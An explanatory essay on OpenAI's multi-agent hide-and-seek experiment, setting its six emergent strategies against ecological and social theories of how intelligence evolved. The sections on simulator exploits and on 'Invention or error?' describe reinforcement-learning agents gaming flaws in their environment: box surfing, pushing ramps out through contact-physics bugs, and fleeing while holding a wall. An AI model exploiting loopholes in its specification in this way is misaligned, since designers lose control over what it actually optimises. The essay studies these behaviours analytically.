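# Tool use in multi-agent hide-and-seek: what it shows about ecological and social pressures on intelligence

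## What is the hide-and-seek experiment, and why is it a mixed case?

In 2019 seven researchers at the AI company OpenAI trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in a three-dimensional world with movable boxes and ramps. Each agent is a simple body in a physics simulation, controlled by a program that changes with experience. The team of hiders scores by staying out of sight, and the team of seekers scores by keeping a hider in view. The only other scoring rule is a penalty for leaving the play area, so agents get no points for using objects. Over several hundred million games, the hiders still learned to drag boxes together into shelters and lock them in place, and the seekers learned to bring ramps up to the shelters and get in over the top. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes six successive strategies, or phases,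 several of which use objects as tools.

The agents learned to use tools even though nobody rewarded them for touching a box. Tool use is hard to learn by trial and error because very few sequences of actions lead to any gain. A hider that shoves one box at random is usually no better hidden than before. Baker and colleagues review earlier projects on tool use, including robots that learned to solve tasks with tools and programs that solved construction puzzles. In those projects, the designers built an incentive to use the tools into the task. In hide-and-seek, that incentive came only from competition with the other team. Some of the results also surprised OpenAI, which wrote that it had not known its environment supported all of the agents' strategies.

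Biologists have long disagreed about whether animals became intelligent mainly because their physical surroundings are hard to cope with or mainly because other animals are. The hide-and-seek agents learned to handle physical objects while playing against opponents that were also learning, so both proposed causes were present in the experiment.

### The ecological and the social explanation

An ecological pressure is a demand on behaviour from the non-social surroundings, such as the need to find food or move through terrain. The anthropologist Katharine Milton argued for the importance of such pressures in Scientific American's *Diet and Primate Evolution*, using howler and spider monkeys that she studied on Barro Colorado Island in Panama. The two are about the same size, but a spider monkey's brain weighs about twice as much. Howlers rely heavily on young leaves and use one or perhaps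 two large fruiting trees a day, while spider monkeys live mostly on ripe fruit and often visit five, ten or more. Trees of one species stand far apart in a tropical forest and bear fruit only in season. Milton proposed that natural selection favoured the larger brain because it helped spider monkeys remember where the trees were and when the fruit would be ready. In published data on other primates, she found that species with high-quality, widely scattered food generally had larger brains than similar-sized species with poorer, more evenly spread food.

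Terrain can matter in the same way. Mugan and MacIver (2020), in *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, simulated a prey animal that had to cross a grid to safety while a predator pursued it. Some of the simulated prey repeated routes that had worked before, and others looked ahead through a tree of possible moves and countermoves. The two methods did about equally well on open grids and on densely cluttered ones. Looking ahead was clearly better on moderately cluttered grids, because the obstacles hid and revealed the predator as the two animals moved. The predator chose its moves the same way on every grid, so the differences between grids came from the layout.

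A social pressure comes from competing or cooperating with others, strictly speaking with members of one's own kind. In *The social function of intellect*, the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey (1976) argued that practical life requires less intellect than it seems to. He read the field studies as showing that chimpanzees learn their techniques for getting food by trial and error or by imitation, which takes knowledge more than reasoning. His example was Robinson Crusoe, who faced many technical problems on his island but found things really difficult only when Man Friday arrived. A companion reacts, so each move changes the problem that the next move has to solve, as in chess, and a good player has to think through the other's possible replies. Humphrey also argued that if outwitting one's fellows brings more offspring, and those fellows belong to the same breeding community, then cleverness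 spreads and everyone's rivals become cleverer, so the process works like a ratchet. But social animals also have to keep the group together while they compete within it, and he considered holding society together the chief role of creative intellect.

Comparisons between species have not settled the matter. Dunbar and Shultz (2017), in *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?*, found some empirical support for every hypothesis they reviewed, but nearly all of it was correlational. Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022), in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, concluded that both factors matter. Basava, Bendixen and colleagues (2026), in *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*, compared 79 species of octopuses, squids and cuttlefish, which mostly live alone. Species from shallow water and from the sea floor had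 larger brains, and the study found no link between brain size and measures of sociality. Basava and colleagues do not treat this as proof of a cause. Nobody can test the causes directly by rerunning primate evolution with less intelligent rivals or with fruit that is easier to find.

Hide-and-seek is relevant to the dispute because a simulation can be rerun with one factor changed, although its agents learn rather than evolve. In a postscript, Humphrey called for a similar laboratory test, in which a subject can reach its goal only by adjusting to conditions that keep changing, partly because of what the subject does. He suggested that the partner in the test might be a computer-driven "social robot", whereas in hide-and-seek both sides are programs.

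The standard game, though, combines ecological and social pressures. The ecological side is everything in the simulation that is not an agent, namely walls that agents have to find their way round and boxes that they have to reach, grab and fit together. There is no food or hunger, so the game leaves out foraging, which is central to Milton's case. The social side consists of opponents who keep improving and team-mates who share a score. It is debatable whether a seeker is a social partner to a hider in Humphrey's strict sense, since the rivals he describes live in one community and breed with one another.

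### The rules of the game

The game runs in MuJoCo, a program that simulates the motion and collision of solid bodies. Each game has 1 to 3 hiders, 1 to 3 seekers, 2 movable ramps and 3 to 9 movable boxes, at least 3 of them elongated. Fixed walls and rooms divide the space. Team sizes, the number and shape of the boxes, the layout and the starting positions vary randomly from game to game, so an agent cannot rely on one memorized route or location.

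Agents are round bodies with three kinds of action, and they can use all three in the same time step:

- **Move.** The agent applies a force forwards, backwards or sideways and a twist that turns it about its vertical axis. It chooses each from a fixed set of strengths.
- **Grab.** This attaches the agent to the nearest object for as long as the action stays on, so that agent and object move together.
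- **Lock.** This fixes an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

Grabbing and locking work only on objects in front of the agent and within a small radius.

The locking rule shapes much of the play. Once hiders have locked a box into a doorway, the seekers can neither push it aside nor unlock it, so they have to find another way in. The rule comes from the designers, not from the laws of mechanics, and it makes a finished shelter far more secure than a heap of real boxes would be.

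The program gives each agent a list of numbers rather than camera images: the position and velocity of objects and other agents, and the size of the boxes. It leaves out whatever lies behind an obstacle or outside a 135-degree cone in front of the agent. Each agent also has 30 lidar-like sensors, spaced evenly around it, that measure the distance to the nearest surface. It receives every agent's team and the time left in the opening period. The agents therefore do not have to learn to recognize boxes, only what to do with them.

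Every game starts with a preparation phase in which nobody scores and the seekers cannot move, so the hiders have time to run away or rearrange their surroundings. At every time step after that, each hider receives +1 if all the hiders are hidden and −1 if any seeker sees any hider. Each seeker receives the opposite. An agent that strays too far outside the play area, an 18-metre square, receives −10.

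### One game in numbers

A full game, or episode, lasts 240 time steps. The preparation phase takes up the first 96 (40 per cent), and the remaining 144 count towards the score. If all the hiders are out of sight for h of those steps, each hider scores h − (144 − h), or 2h − 144 points, apart from penalties. This total ranges from −144 to +144, and the hiders must all stay hidden for more than 72 steps to get a positive score.

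In a game with two hiders and one seeker, the hiders might spend the 96 opening steps dragging two boxes towards a corner room, with one hider still outside when the seeker is released. The seeker sees that hider for 20 steps before it gets inside and closes the gap, then sees nobody for the remaining 124. Each hider, including the one already inside when the seeker was released, loses 20 points and gains 124, for a total of +104, and the seeker ends on −104. If there were three hiders, and two stayed in a sealed shelter while the third was in plain view throughout, all three would end on −144. Hiders get no credit for a nearly finished shelter, and seekers gain nothing extra by finding a second hider while they have the first in view.

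Since one team's gain is exactly the other's loss, the scores alone don't show whether the agents are getting better. A match between two beginners and a match between two experts could both end at +10 and −10. So Baker and colleagues also measured how far the agents moved boxes and ramps and how many they locked.

### How the agents learn

The agents learn by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which a program receives a number, called the reward, for what it does and adjusts itself to collect more. Training adjusts the policy, the rule that turns what an agent observes into actions. In this experiment the policy is a neural network, in effect a long formula with many adjustable numbers called parameters. The standard model has about 1.6 million. Given an observation, the policy assigns a probability to each possible action, and the agent draws its action from those probabilities.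 The actions are close to random at first, but training changes the parameters so that actions that turned out well become more probable.

"Turned out well" needs a definition, because the consequences of an action may come much later. The quantity that each agent's training tries to increase is the return, the sum of its future rewards with later ones counting for slightly less:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ = 0.998.

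The discount on future points is mild. At the first step of a game, a point to be scored just after the preparation phase counts for about 83 per cent of its full value, and one to be scored at the end counts for about 62 per cent. An agent that valued only the next few steps would have no use for the preparation phase, when no points can be scored.

A second network, the critic or value function, estimates the return that an agent can expect from the present situation. Training compares what happened with what the critic predicted. At each step the error is

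δ = r + γV(next state) − V(present state),

where V is the critic's estimate. The advantage of an action, a measure of how much better or worse than expected it proved, is the sum of this error and the later ones, with weights that shrink by a factor of 0.998 × 0.95 at each step. This procedure has the name Generalized Advantage Estimation.

An agent can learn from a period without rewards because the critic estimates its future score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this estimate is 10 points for a hider whose shelter has a gap, and 30 points once the hider has pulled a box across. The reward at that moment is 0, but the error is 0.998 × 30 − 10, or about +20, so training makes the move more probable. The points themselves would give a far weaker signal. If the hider closes the gap at step 40, the first scored step comes 56 steps later, when the weight has shrunk to about 5 per cent.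 The critic must therefore learn from many games that closed shelters precede good scores before it can pass the credit back to the act of closing them.

During training, the critic has access to the full state of the game, including everything that walls hide from the agent it is evaluating. The policy acts only on the agent's own observations and memory, and the critic is not used when trained agents play. The agents therefore do not cheat, but their training relied on evaluations that used information they could not observe, and no animal learns or evolves with that kind of help. Baker and colleagues found this help important to progress at their scale of training.

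To change the policy they used Proximal Policy Optimization, a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small, cautious steps. It looks at each recorded action and computes the ratio ρ between the probability that the new policy gives the action and the probability that the old one gave it. With A for the advantage, the algorithm then maximizes the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) × A).

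Here "clip" means that any ratio below 0.8 is set to 0.8 and any ratio above 1.2 is set to 1.2. Suppose the old policy locked a certain box with a probability of 10 per cent, and locking it proved better than expected. Raising the probability to 12 per cent improves the objective, but raising it further to 15 per cent adds nothing, because the clipped term has stopped growing. If locking had proved worse than expected, the benefit of lowering the probability would end at 8 per cent. Changes are limited in this way because the recorded games provide information about the old policy but rather little about a very different one. The next round starts from the new probability, with new games, and can go further.

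The network has to handle a varying number of objects. It first combines information about each object with the agent's own state into a list of 128 numbers, using one formula for all boxes and another for all ramps. It then applies self-attention, an operation also used in language models, so that the description of each object can take account of the others. For example, a box matters more if it would close the last opening. The calculation leaves out objects outside the agent's view. The network averages what remains, adds the agent's own state again and feeds the result to an LSTM, a type of short-term memory that carries information from one time step to the next. Without such a memory, a seeker would have no record of a hider that had just slipped behind a wall. Finally, the network uses the memory's output to compute the probabilities for moving, grabbing and locking.

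Training alternates between playing games and adjusting the networks. Many computers play games with the current policy, cut the recordings into pieces of ten time steps, and collect 320,000 pieces, or 3.2 million steps, in a buffer. The learning program then makes 60 small adjustments to the networks, each based on 64,000 pieces, and sends the new parameters back to the computers. It discards each piece after at most four such rounds, so it always learns from games played with a nearly current policy. OpenAI had used the same infrastructure to train OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, and Dactyl, which controlled a robot hand.

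Baker and colleagues stress that the agents had no direct incentive to handle objects or to explore. This is true of the game's rewards, but the training settings also include an entropy coefficient of 0.01. In algorithms of this type, an entropy term is a small bonus for varying actions. It helps keep a policy from settling too early on one habit, but it doesn't favour moving boxes over other actions, so it can't by itself explain why the agents built shelters.

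### Self-play and the autocurriculum

The experiment uses self-play, training in which the policy being trained, or copies of it, also controls the opponents. In the standard version, all hiders and seekers share one set of parameters, but each agent's observations include its role, and each has its own memory and acts independently. The seekers are adapting opponents that keep learning throughout, and any improvement in hiding gives them a harder problem. Self-play also keeps the opposition at a suitable level, since beginners play against beginners. Hunter and hunted do not share a brain in nature, but the shared parameters seem to matter little, because Baker and colleagues also saw all six phases when every agent had its own parameters, although this took more training.

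Baker and colleagues call the lessons that such opponents can provide an "autocurriculum", a term they took from *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019). In machine learning, a curriculum is a sequence of tasks that somebody has arranged so that each prepares the learner for the next. An autocurriculum is a sequence of new challenges that learning agents create for one another as they adapt. A challenge here is any change that makes a learner's current behavior more or less valuable compared with the alternatives. For example, when seekers learn to climb into shelters, a hider's shelter becomes less valuable even though the shelter itself has not changed.

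Leibo and colleagues illustrate this with the game of Go. Suppose one person plays alone on a board of 19 by 19 points, placing black stones to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to put stones all along the edge, and once the player finds it, there is nothing left to learn. With a second player, whose white stones get in the way, the same board has occupied people for thousands of years. The lone player would need someone to keep inventing new boards, but two players create new problems for each other by trying to win. When a player's old strategy stops working, the search for a better one leads them to explore, even if they didn't set out to.

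Leibo and colleagues apply the concept to evolution as well as to learning. One of their examples is Humphrey's ratchet, in which having cleverer companions makes it necessary to be cleverer still. Baker and colleagues make a similar comparison with arms races between species, in which a new adaptation in one species changes the task facing its neighbours. The comparison applies to the pattern of challenge and response but not to the mechanism, since the hide-and-seek agents neither reproduce nor inherit anything, and a single network is trained on the experience of all of them.

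An autocurriculum can also stop producing new strategies or keep repeating old ones. In rock-paper-scissors, two learning opponents can cycle endlessly from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock without finding anything new. Where there are only a few possible strategies, Leibo and colleagues expect play to approach an equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing strategy. They think a long run of innovations is more likely in games with a very large space of strategies, such as chess and Go. All these games have adapting opponents, but how much there is to discover depends on the rest of the game. In hide-and-seek, that means the world, with its boxes, ramps and walls, its physics and its rule about locks.

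Under the scoring rule, a hider alone in the full world, with every box and ramp but no seeker, would be hidden at every step and collect +144 whatever it did, so it would have no reason to learn anything. Hiders facing skilled seekers on an empty plain would have a reason to hide, but they could only run because there would be nothing to hide behind. Building shelters and using ramps therefore requires both an opponent and a world with suitable objects in it.

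Baker and colleagues nevertheless write that the strategies are "solely a result of the autocurriculum". This is fair as a claim about incentives, because nothing else in the game gave the agents a reason to touch a box, but it is too strong as a claim about where the strategies come from. It also conflicts with their own remark that the space of strategies in this environment is bounded and will probably not produce more than the six phases. That limit can hardly come from the opponents' readiness to adapt. OpenAI's shorter account of the project credits the competition together with "the simple dynamics of hide-and-seek", which is closer to what the rules imply.

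## What happened in the six phases, and what brought on each?

Baker and colleagues trained the standard agents in three independent runs and describe one sequence of strategies. The hiders and seekers took between about 10 million and about 270 million games to answer each other's latest strategy. The timings in the table are from Baker and colleagues, except the one for surf defence, which comes from *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, a Quanta Magazine feature that quotes some of the researchers.

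| Phase | Team that changes | Games since training began | Games since the previous phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | both | from the start | – |
| Fort building | hiders | 25 million | 25 million |
| Ramp use | seekers | 100 million | 75 million |
| Ramp defence | hiders | 110 million | 10 million |
| Box surfing | seekers | 380 million | 270 million |
| Surf defence | hiders | 458 million | 78 million |

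All of these numbers are approximate. Quanta Magazine reports that box surfing appeared after almost 390 million games, and Baker and colleagues elsewhere say the standard model took 132.3 million games, or 34 hours of training, to reach ramp defence. Even so, more than half of the whole period clearly passed between ramp defence and box surfing, and neither team added a strategy to the list during that time.

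### From chasing to forts

A seeker that happens to turn towards a hider earns points, so seekers learn to chase. Hiders that stay in the open then lose points, so they learn to run. This first phase requires only a floor to run across and some fixed walls that block the view, and the agents don't have to move any objects.

Running is a poor defence against a seeker that chases well, because the seeker sees the hider again each time it rounds a corner. As the seekers get better at chasing, hiders gain more from cover that a seeker cannot walk around. After about 25 million games, the hiders began to drag boxes together or against existing walls and lock them in place.

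Several features of the game make it possible for the hiders to build shelters. Agents can pull the boxes, some of which are long enough to fill a wide gap, and the fixed rooms already form most of a shelter, so closing a doorway may be enough. The preparation phase and the locking rule also help. Even so, the hiders learned slowly, probably because a nearly finished shelter earns them no reward.

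### Ramps, and the defence against them

A closed fort makes chasing useless, since seekers can run all the way round it without seeing anybody. The fort has no roof, and hiders cannot add one because agents cannot lift boxes. Agents also cannot jump, so seekers cannot get over a bare wall, but a ramp lets them gain height by moving forward. About 75 million games after the first forts, seekers learned to push a ramp to the fort, run up it and drop in over the wall.

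The seekers had little reason to use the ramps before the hiders built forts, although the ramps had been there since the first game. While the hiders were still running about in the open, a seeker that stopped to fetch a ramp would only have lost sight of them.

Seekers took a long time to learn to use ramps because the complete manoeuvre is hard to hit on by accident. A seeker has to reach the ramp, grab it, drag it to the fort, leave it at a usable angle and then run up it, and only the last step earns a reward. If each of these five steps happened independently by chance in one game in ten (an invented figure), all five would happen in one game in 100,000. Training would have to pick out that success from many games in which moving the ramp brought no gain. Researchers who want agents to learn ramp use faster therefore make the accident more likely. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement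 Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023) describes a training method that favours starting positions with the ramp right next to the wall and the agents next to the ramp.

The hiders learned to keep the ramps from the seekers in only about 10 million games. During the preparation phase, they dragged the ramps to the edge of the play area, far from where they were going to build, and locked them there. Quanta Magazine also shows hiders taking the ramps into the fort, which works just as well. This defence works because ramps can be moved and locked, there are only two of them, and the seekers have to wait while the hiders move them. The hiders probably learned it quickly because they already knew how to grab, drag and lock boxes, whereas the seekers had needed to learn a long manoeuvre from the beginning.

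### Box surfing and surf defence

The OpenAI team expected the development to end there, since the hiders had apparently taken away the seekers' only useful tool. But the seekers could still climb a locked ramp, even though nobody could move it. After about 380 million games, they learned to bring an unlocked box to the edge of the play area, where the ramps stood, and to use a ramp to get on top of the box. They then rode the box across the floor to the fort. The researchers named this "box surfing".

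The ride depends on a peculiarity in how agents move. A person who stands on a crate and grips it cannot make it glide across a room. To go forwards, the person has to push backwards on the crate with their feet, and the two forces cancel out for person and crate together. In the hide-and-seek world, an agent's movement action applies a force directly to its own body, and Baker and colleagues explain that it does so whether or not the agent is touching the ground. If the agent is holding the box beneath it, the two move as one. With F for the force of the movement action and f for the friction between box and floor, their acceleration is

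a = (F − f) / (mass of agent + mass of box),

provided that F is larger than f. For the person on the crate, F would be zero, because nothing outside the pair is pushing them. The simulated agent moves as though somebody were towing it on an invisible rope.

This rule had applied since the first game, and surfing would already have worked while the ramps were free, but it would have been less direct than pushing a ramp straight to the fort. By locking the ramps far away, the hiders blocked the direct route and made surfing worth learning, which is a challenge in Leibo and colleagues' sense. The seekers then went about 270 million games without discovering surfing. They were under pressure to find a way in throughout, so the pressure can explain why surfing was useful once they found it, but not why they found it when they did.

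Surfing also requires a spare box. Hiders who need only two or three boxes for their fort leave the others unlocked. Around 458 million games into training, the hiders learned to lock the boxes they were not using before they built the fort. They had known how to lock objects for more than 400 million games, but this defence takes more time than the earlier one. With the maximum of nine boxes and both ramps, there are eleven objects to secure in 96 steps. A lone hider would have fewer than nine steps for each, including the time to reach it, while three hiders who divide the work would have about 26. Locking most of the spare boxes may not help, because a seeker can surf on a single unlocked one.

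### Identifying a phase

Baker and colleagues judged when each phase began from the reward curves, counts of what happened to the objects, and recordings of games.

In *AutoDIME* (2022), which used a smaller version of the game with four phases, the hiders' reward changes direction with each phase. It falls as seekers learn to chase, rises with the first barricades, falls again when seekers use ramps and rises when hiders take the ramps away. In the full game, counting these turning points would miss the last phase, because the hiders' reward kept falling after they had learned to lock the boxes. Baker and colleagues suggest that teams of one or two hiders often did not have enough time to lock all the boxes.

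A team can learn something new while its average score falls, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that games with one, two and three hiders are equally common and that the hiders' average score is 0 in each. The seekers then get better at surfing, and the hiders learn to lock boxes, but only teams of three manage to lock all of them in time. The teams of three rise to +30 and the smaller teams fall to −30, so the overall average is now (30 − 30 − 30)/3, or −10. The curve of average scores would show only a decline, although the hiders have a new defence that works whenever there are enough of them to carry it out.

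A team's reward can also rise without a new strategy, because the team has become more accurate at something it already knew or because its opponents have become worse. OpenAI considers rating systems such as Elo, which rank players by their results against one another. These can show that the current agents beat earlier ones, but not whether they do so with a new strategy or by playing an old one better.

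Object use is a more direct measure of behaviour. Baker and colleagues recorded the largest distance that any box or ramp moved and the number of boxes and ramps locked, both during the preparation phase and over the whole game. The split is useful because only hiders can act on objects during preparation. When hiders build forts, they move and lock many more boxes during preparation. When seekers start using ramps, ramp movement increases in the main part of the game. Hiders respond by leaving more ramps locked at the end of preparation. In surf defence, hiders lock more boxes during preparation.

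These measures also miss some differences in behaviour. As OpenAI points out, the distance an object has moved does not show which way it went, so a ramp that a seeker pushes ten metres towards a fort counts the same as one it pushes ten metres away. Box surfing is especially hard to identify, because a seeker dragging a box and a seeker riding one can produce the same number, and only someone watching the games can tell them apart.

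The count of six phases depends partly on how the behaviours are grouped. Hiding a ramp in the fort and locking it at the edge of the area could count as two defences, while running and chasing count as one phase even though each team learns a different skill. The measurements support the order of the main changes, and with three runs that order is unlikely to be due to one unusual starting point. But three runs are too few to say much about how widely the timings would vary.

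### Which of the phases involve tool use?

Baker and colleagues cite *Animal Tool Behavior* by Shumaker, Walkup and Beck (2011), a standard reference that defines tool use by three conditions. The tool must be a loose object, or an attached one that the animal can manipulate. The animal must use it to change the form, position or condition of another object, another organism or itself more efficiently than it otherwise could. The animal must also hold and directly manipulate the tool before or during use, and be responsible for orienting it properly. The definition concerns only behaviour, so researchers can apply it to a simulated agent without deciding what the agent understands.

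Ramp use meets all the conditions for tool use. The ramp is loose, and the seeker drags it against the wall to get to a place it could not otherwise reach. Running up a ramp that is already leaning against a fort is not tool use, because the seeker had no part in placing it.

A single box that a hider drags into a doorway also counts as a tool. It changes where the seekers can go and what they can see, and the definition allows the hider to handle the box before using it. A fort made of several boxes is a less clear case. Nobody holds or steers a finished fort, and researchers who study animal behaviour commonly treat nests and dams as constructions rather than tools. It is reasonable to call each box a tool when it closed a gap, and to leave open whether the finished fort is one.

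Surfing fits the definition of tool use surprisingly well. The seeker brings the box to the ramp, holds it throughout the ride and uses it to change its own position. The definition does not require the motion to be possible outside a simulator. Only the box counts as a tool here, because the hiders put the ramp in place and the seeker cannot move it, which makes the ramp part of the terrain for the seeker.

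The other three phases do not involve tool use by this standard. Running and chasing involve no objects. A hider that locks a ramp at the edge of the area manipulates an object, but only to prevent another agent from using it, not to change anything else. The same is true of locking the spare boxes. The paper's abstract says that "many" of the phases require "sophisticated tool use and coordination", which is generous given that three of the six involve tool use.

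The agents learned where to put the boxes and ramps, but they do not make tools. These objects come ready-made, and no action in the game can reshape them. Igor Mordatch, one of the researchers, maintained in Quanta Magazine that the demonstration differed from earlier game-playing systems, and the article incorrectly explains the difference by saying that the agents taught themselves to make their own tools.

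### Other exploits of the simulator

Box surfing is the best known of several behaviours that exploited how the designers had built the world. The technology site Packt Hub lists others that OpenAI reported. Hiders used flaws in the simulated contact between objects to remove ramps from the play area. Seekers learned to launch themselves by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. A simulator calculates collisions in small time steps and may let two objects overlap slightly before it pushes them apart, which allows movements that real solid objects would never make.

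Another exploit appeared in early versions of the game, where the floor had no boundary. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), hiders learned to grab a wall and run backwards forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers. Packt Hub describes the same trick with a box and says that it happened in rare cases. In response, the researchers changed the environment and added a 10-point penalty for straying too far from the play area. Without this penalty, a hider could do well and never build anything.

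That exploit, carrying a shield while running away, is physically reasonable and counts as tool use under the definition above. The designers objected to it because it defeated the purpose of the game, not because it relied on a fault in the calculation of forces. Hiders who push a ramp out of the area, by contrast, exploit an error in the contact physics. Box surfing lies somewhere between the two, because the simulator reliably follows its rule of motion, but the rule allows something that physics does not.

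### Invention or error?

Quanta Magazine presents surfing as an invention in its headline and writes that the agents used tools more innovatively than the human programmers had imagined. Bowen Baker told the magazine that the researchers "were not expecting that to happen" and found it exciting. There is a good argument for calling surfing an invention, because the seekers had lost the use of their ramps and overcame the obstacle by combining a locked ramp, a spare box and a way of moving that nobody had pointed out to them. They learned by acting in their simulated world that an agent on top of a box can drive it along. They had no access to real physics, so they could not know that this would be impossible there.

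*AI Finds A Way*, by contrast, describes surfing under the heading "Break the Simulator", as a case of learning systems repeatedly finding bugs that their designers had overlooked. Baker and colleagues take much the same view in their paper's closing discussion. They group surfing with the hiders who ran off behind a box and the agents that exploited inaccuracies in the physics, and they treat all of these as unwanted behaviours that better environments should prevent. On this reading, surfing is the result of a mistake by the designers and has little value as an example of problem-solving, because a robot that had learned it would fail with a real crate.

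The two readings differ mainly over what box surfing is evidence for. Seekers learned ramp use and box surfing in the same way. They stumbled on a sequence of actions that let them see the hiders, and training made that sequence more probable. Neither the reward nor the algorithm distinguishes a legitimate trick from an illegitimate one. Surfing is therefore fair evidence that this kind of training can find long, unobvious sequences of actions, but poor evidence about what a physical world like ours would lead agents to do.

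The word "bug" also makes the boundary between proper and improper tricks seem clearer than it is. The locks that hold the forts together are just as unrealistic as surfing, and an agent can't tell that the designers included locks deliberately but allowed surfing by accident. If agents had been able to push themselves only when touching the ground, surfing would have been impossible and locking the spare boxes would have been pointless. The seekers would have needed some other answer to ramp defence, if there was one. Two of the six phases, and about three quarters of the training time, therefore result from one rule of motion that nobody had thought through.

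Wojciech Jaśkowski, a computer scientist at the Swiss company Nnaisense, told Quanta Magazine that he saw "no groundbreaking methods" and asked whether the result was surprising after what similar systems had done in Dota 2 and StarCraft. His criticism of the algorithm is fair, because the algorithm was standard. But it doesn't settle whether the sequence of strategies is robust, which depends on whether other people can reproduce it.

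### Later reproductions

Mei, Fu and colleagues (2023) came closest to repeating the experiment. In *SRL*, they describe a system they built for running reinforcement learning on very large computer clusters, which they tested on hide-and-seek using the environment settings, network and training settings from Baker and colleagues. Their agents went through running and chasing, building forts with locked boxes, using ramps and locking ramps. The existing open systems they tried could not handle training on this scale.

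Mei and colleagues' agents learned to lock ramps in as little as a third of the time OpenAI had reported when CPUs computed the agents' actions, and in as little as a fifth when GPUs did. The machines may not have been equal, since OpenAI had disclosed neither its system nor its hardware. Mei and colleagues also doubled the size of the play area without lengthening the games, so agents had farther to go to fetch boxes. With the same computing resources, the agents needed almost twice as long to learn to lock the ramps. A run with more than 15,000 CPU cores and 32 GPUs halved the training time.

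This is good evidence that the first four phases do not depend on a peculiarity of OpenAI's training software. It is not fully independent, because Yi Wu co-wrote both papers and the world and settings were deliberately kept the same. Mei and colleagues also credit the original experiment with only four stages and measure progress up to the fourth. At OpenAI's pace, surfing would have taken a further 270 million games, so their results neither confirm it nor count against it.

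Kamal, Niazi and Afzal (2023), in *Replication of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem*, claim to have reached the first two phases with far less training. Their seekers learned to chase after 1.6 million steps, and their hiders learned to shut themselves in after 2.3 million. They compare this with about 2 million and 25 million steps for OpenAI, but the 25 million figure counts complete games of 240 steps each, or about 6 billion steps. Correcting this makes the difference look even larger, but the two tasks are too different for the comparison to mean much.

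The differences all make the hiders' task easier to learn. Kamal and colleagues trained their hiders on four levels of increasing difficulty and rewarded them for closing a door or window, whereas OpenAI's hiders had to discover that closing one was worthwhile. Without the graded levels, the hiders learned to run away but had not learned to build a shelter after 3.3 million steps. The agents could also fly, so the researchers left out the ramps and counted a seeker's flight through a window as ramp use. This does not meet the definition of tool use, because the seeker handles no object. Their work shows that suitable lessons can teach agents to barricade quickly, but it does not show that agents would learn this through competition alone. As in OpenAI's work, the agents found faults in the simulator. Seekers that were hit at high speed passed through walls, and hiders wedged themselves into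 corners to avoid the penalty for a collision.

In the most recent version, from *AgentGarten* (2026), one hider and one seeker take turns in a physical world, which they see through first-person images generated by a neural network. The hider moved a panel to block an entrance and had a shelter by round 4. The seeker carried a ramp to an inner wall and was climbing over by round 10. When the seeker's leap fell short in one episode, it moved the ramp closer to the wall and tried again. OpenAI's agents needed 25 million games to start building shelters and 100 million to start using ramps. A policy that starts from random actions does not learn to wall itself in within four games, so either each round includes a lot of training or the agents already knew a lot when they started. Either way, the round numbers do not measure how hard the strategies are to discover.

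The shelter again came before the ramp, but this agreement is weaker support than it seems, because it reflects how the strategies depend on one another more than how the agents learn. A seeker has no use for a ramp until a wall stands between it and the hider, and a hider has no reason to lock a ramp until a seeker has climbed one. Any two competent learners given these objects would probably go through the steps in the same order, if they went through them at all.

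## Is an opponent a social pressure or an ecological one?

In every phase after the first, one team responds to something the other had learned. Whether hide-and-seek therefore supports the social explanation depends on how one classifies the opposing team. A seeker could represent a rival of the hider's own kind, which would make it a social pressure. It could also represent a predator, which biologists usually count as part of an animal's ecology, though the game fits neither description completely.

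### Opponents as rivals of the same kind

In the standard game, hiders and seekers have the same bodies, actions and policy. A biologist would put two animals this alike in one species. Ashton, Kennedy and Radford (2020), in *Interactions with conspecific outsiders as drivers of cognitive evolution*, use a similar test to distinguish predators from rivals outside an animal's own group. Predators hunt another species, whereas rivals belong to the same species and both make and receive threats. Hiders and seekers are like rivals in this respect, because the same policy controls both.

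Hiders and seekers share parameters, so their contest also resembles the ratchet that Humphrey described, which depends on the rivals belonging to one breeding community. The shared parameters work somewhat like a shared gene pool. When training improves how seekers drag ramps, it adjusts the same parameters that control how hiders drag boxes.

Later accounts of "Machiavellian" intelligence make the rivalry more explicit. In Gavrilets and Vose's *The dynamics of Machiavellian intelligence*, a mathematical model of human evolution, males compete for mates with strategies that they invent or learn from others. Genes control how easily a male learns strategies and how many his brain can hold. His chance of winning a contest depends on the difference between the total value of his strategies and his rival's, so each improvement by one male makes the others' strategies less useful. In simulated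 populations of 50 to 150 individuals, both abilities stayed close to zero for thousands of generations, then rose rapidly until the disadvantages of a large brain stopped the increase.

Hide-and-seek has the same kind of relative scoring, and each team's progress determines what the other has to do. But the model is built so that there are always more strategies to find. Brains invent them at a small constant rate, and each strategy is just two numbers, one for how much it helps and one for how hard it is to learn. A hide-and-seek agent has to find strategies that work with particular boxes, ramps and walls. The model shows how rivalry can reward cleverness, but it doesn't show that rivalry alone would lead agents to build anything like a fort.

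### Opponents as predators

Seekers hunt by sight, and hiders flee or take cover. Ashton and colleagues point out that a predator is only a threat, while a rival can also be an opportunity, for example if it has a territory or a mate. A seeker has nothing a hider could want, so it is only a threat. Seekers are therefore predators by this test, but they are rivals by another test in the same article, which considers who plays which role.

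Humphrey's own essay also supports the ecological reading, because he treated being hunted as the same kind of problem as finding food and shelter. He listed avoiding danger among the practical problems that Crusoe faced before Friday arrived. The life of wild gorillas seemed simple to him partly because they had few predators, provided they knew how to avoid them.

The label matters because predation is a competing explanation for some of the evidence for the social brain hypothesis, which holds that complex social life was a major cause of large brains. Much of that evidence comes from species in which the two occur together. Van der Bijl and Kolm (2016), in *Why direct effects of predation complicate the social brain hypothesis*, argue that predators could produce this pattern on their own, because larger brains may help animals escape and danger may also lead them to live in groups.

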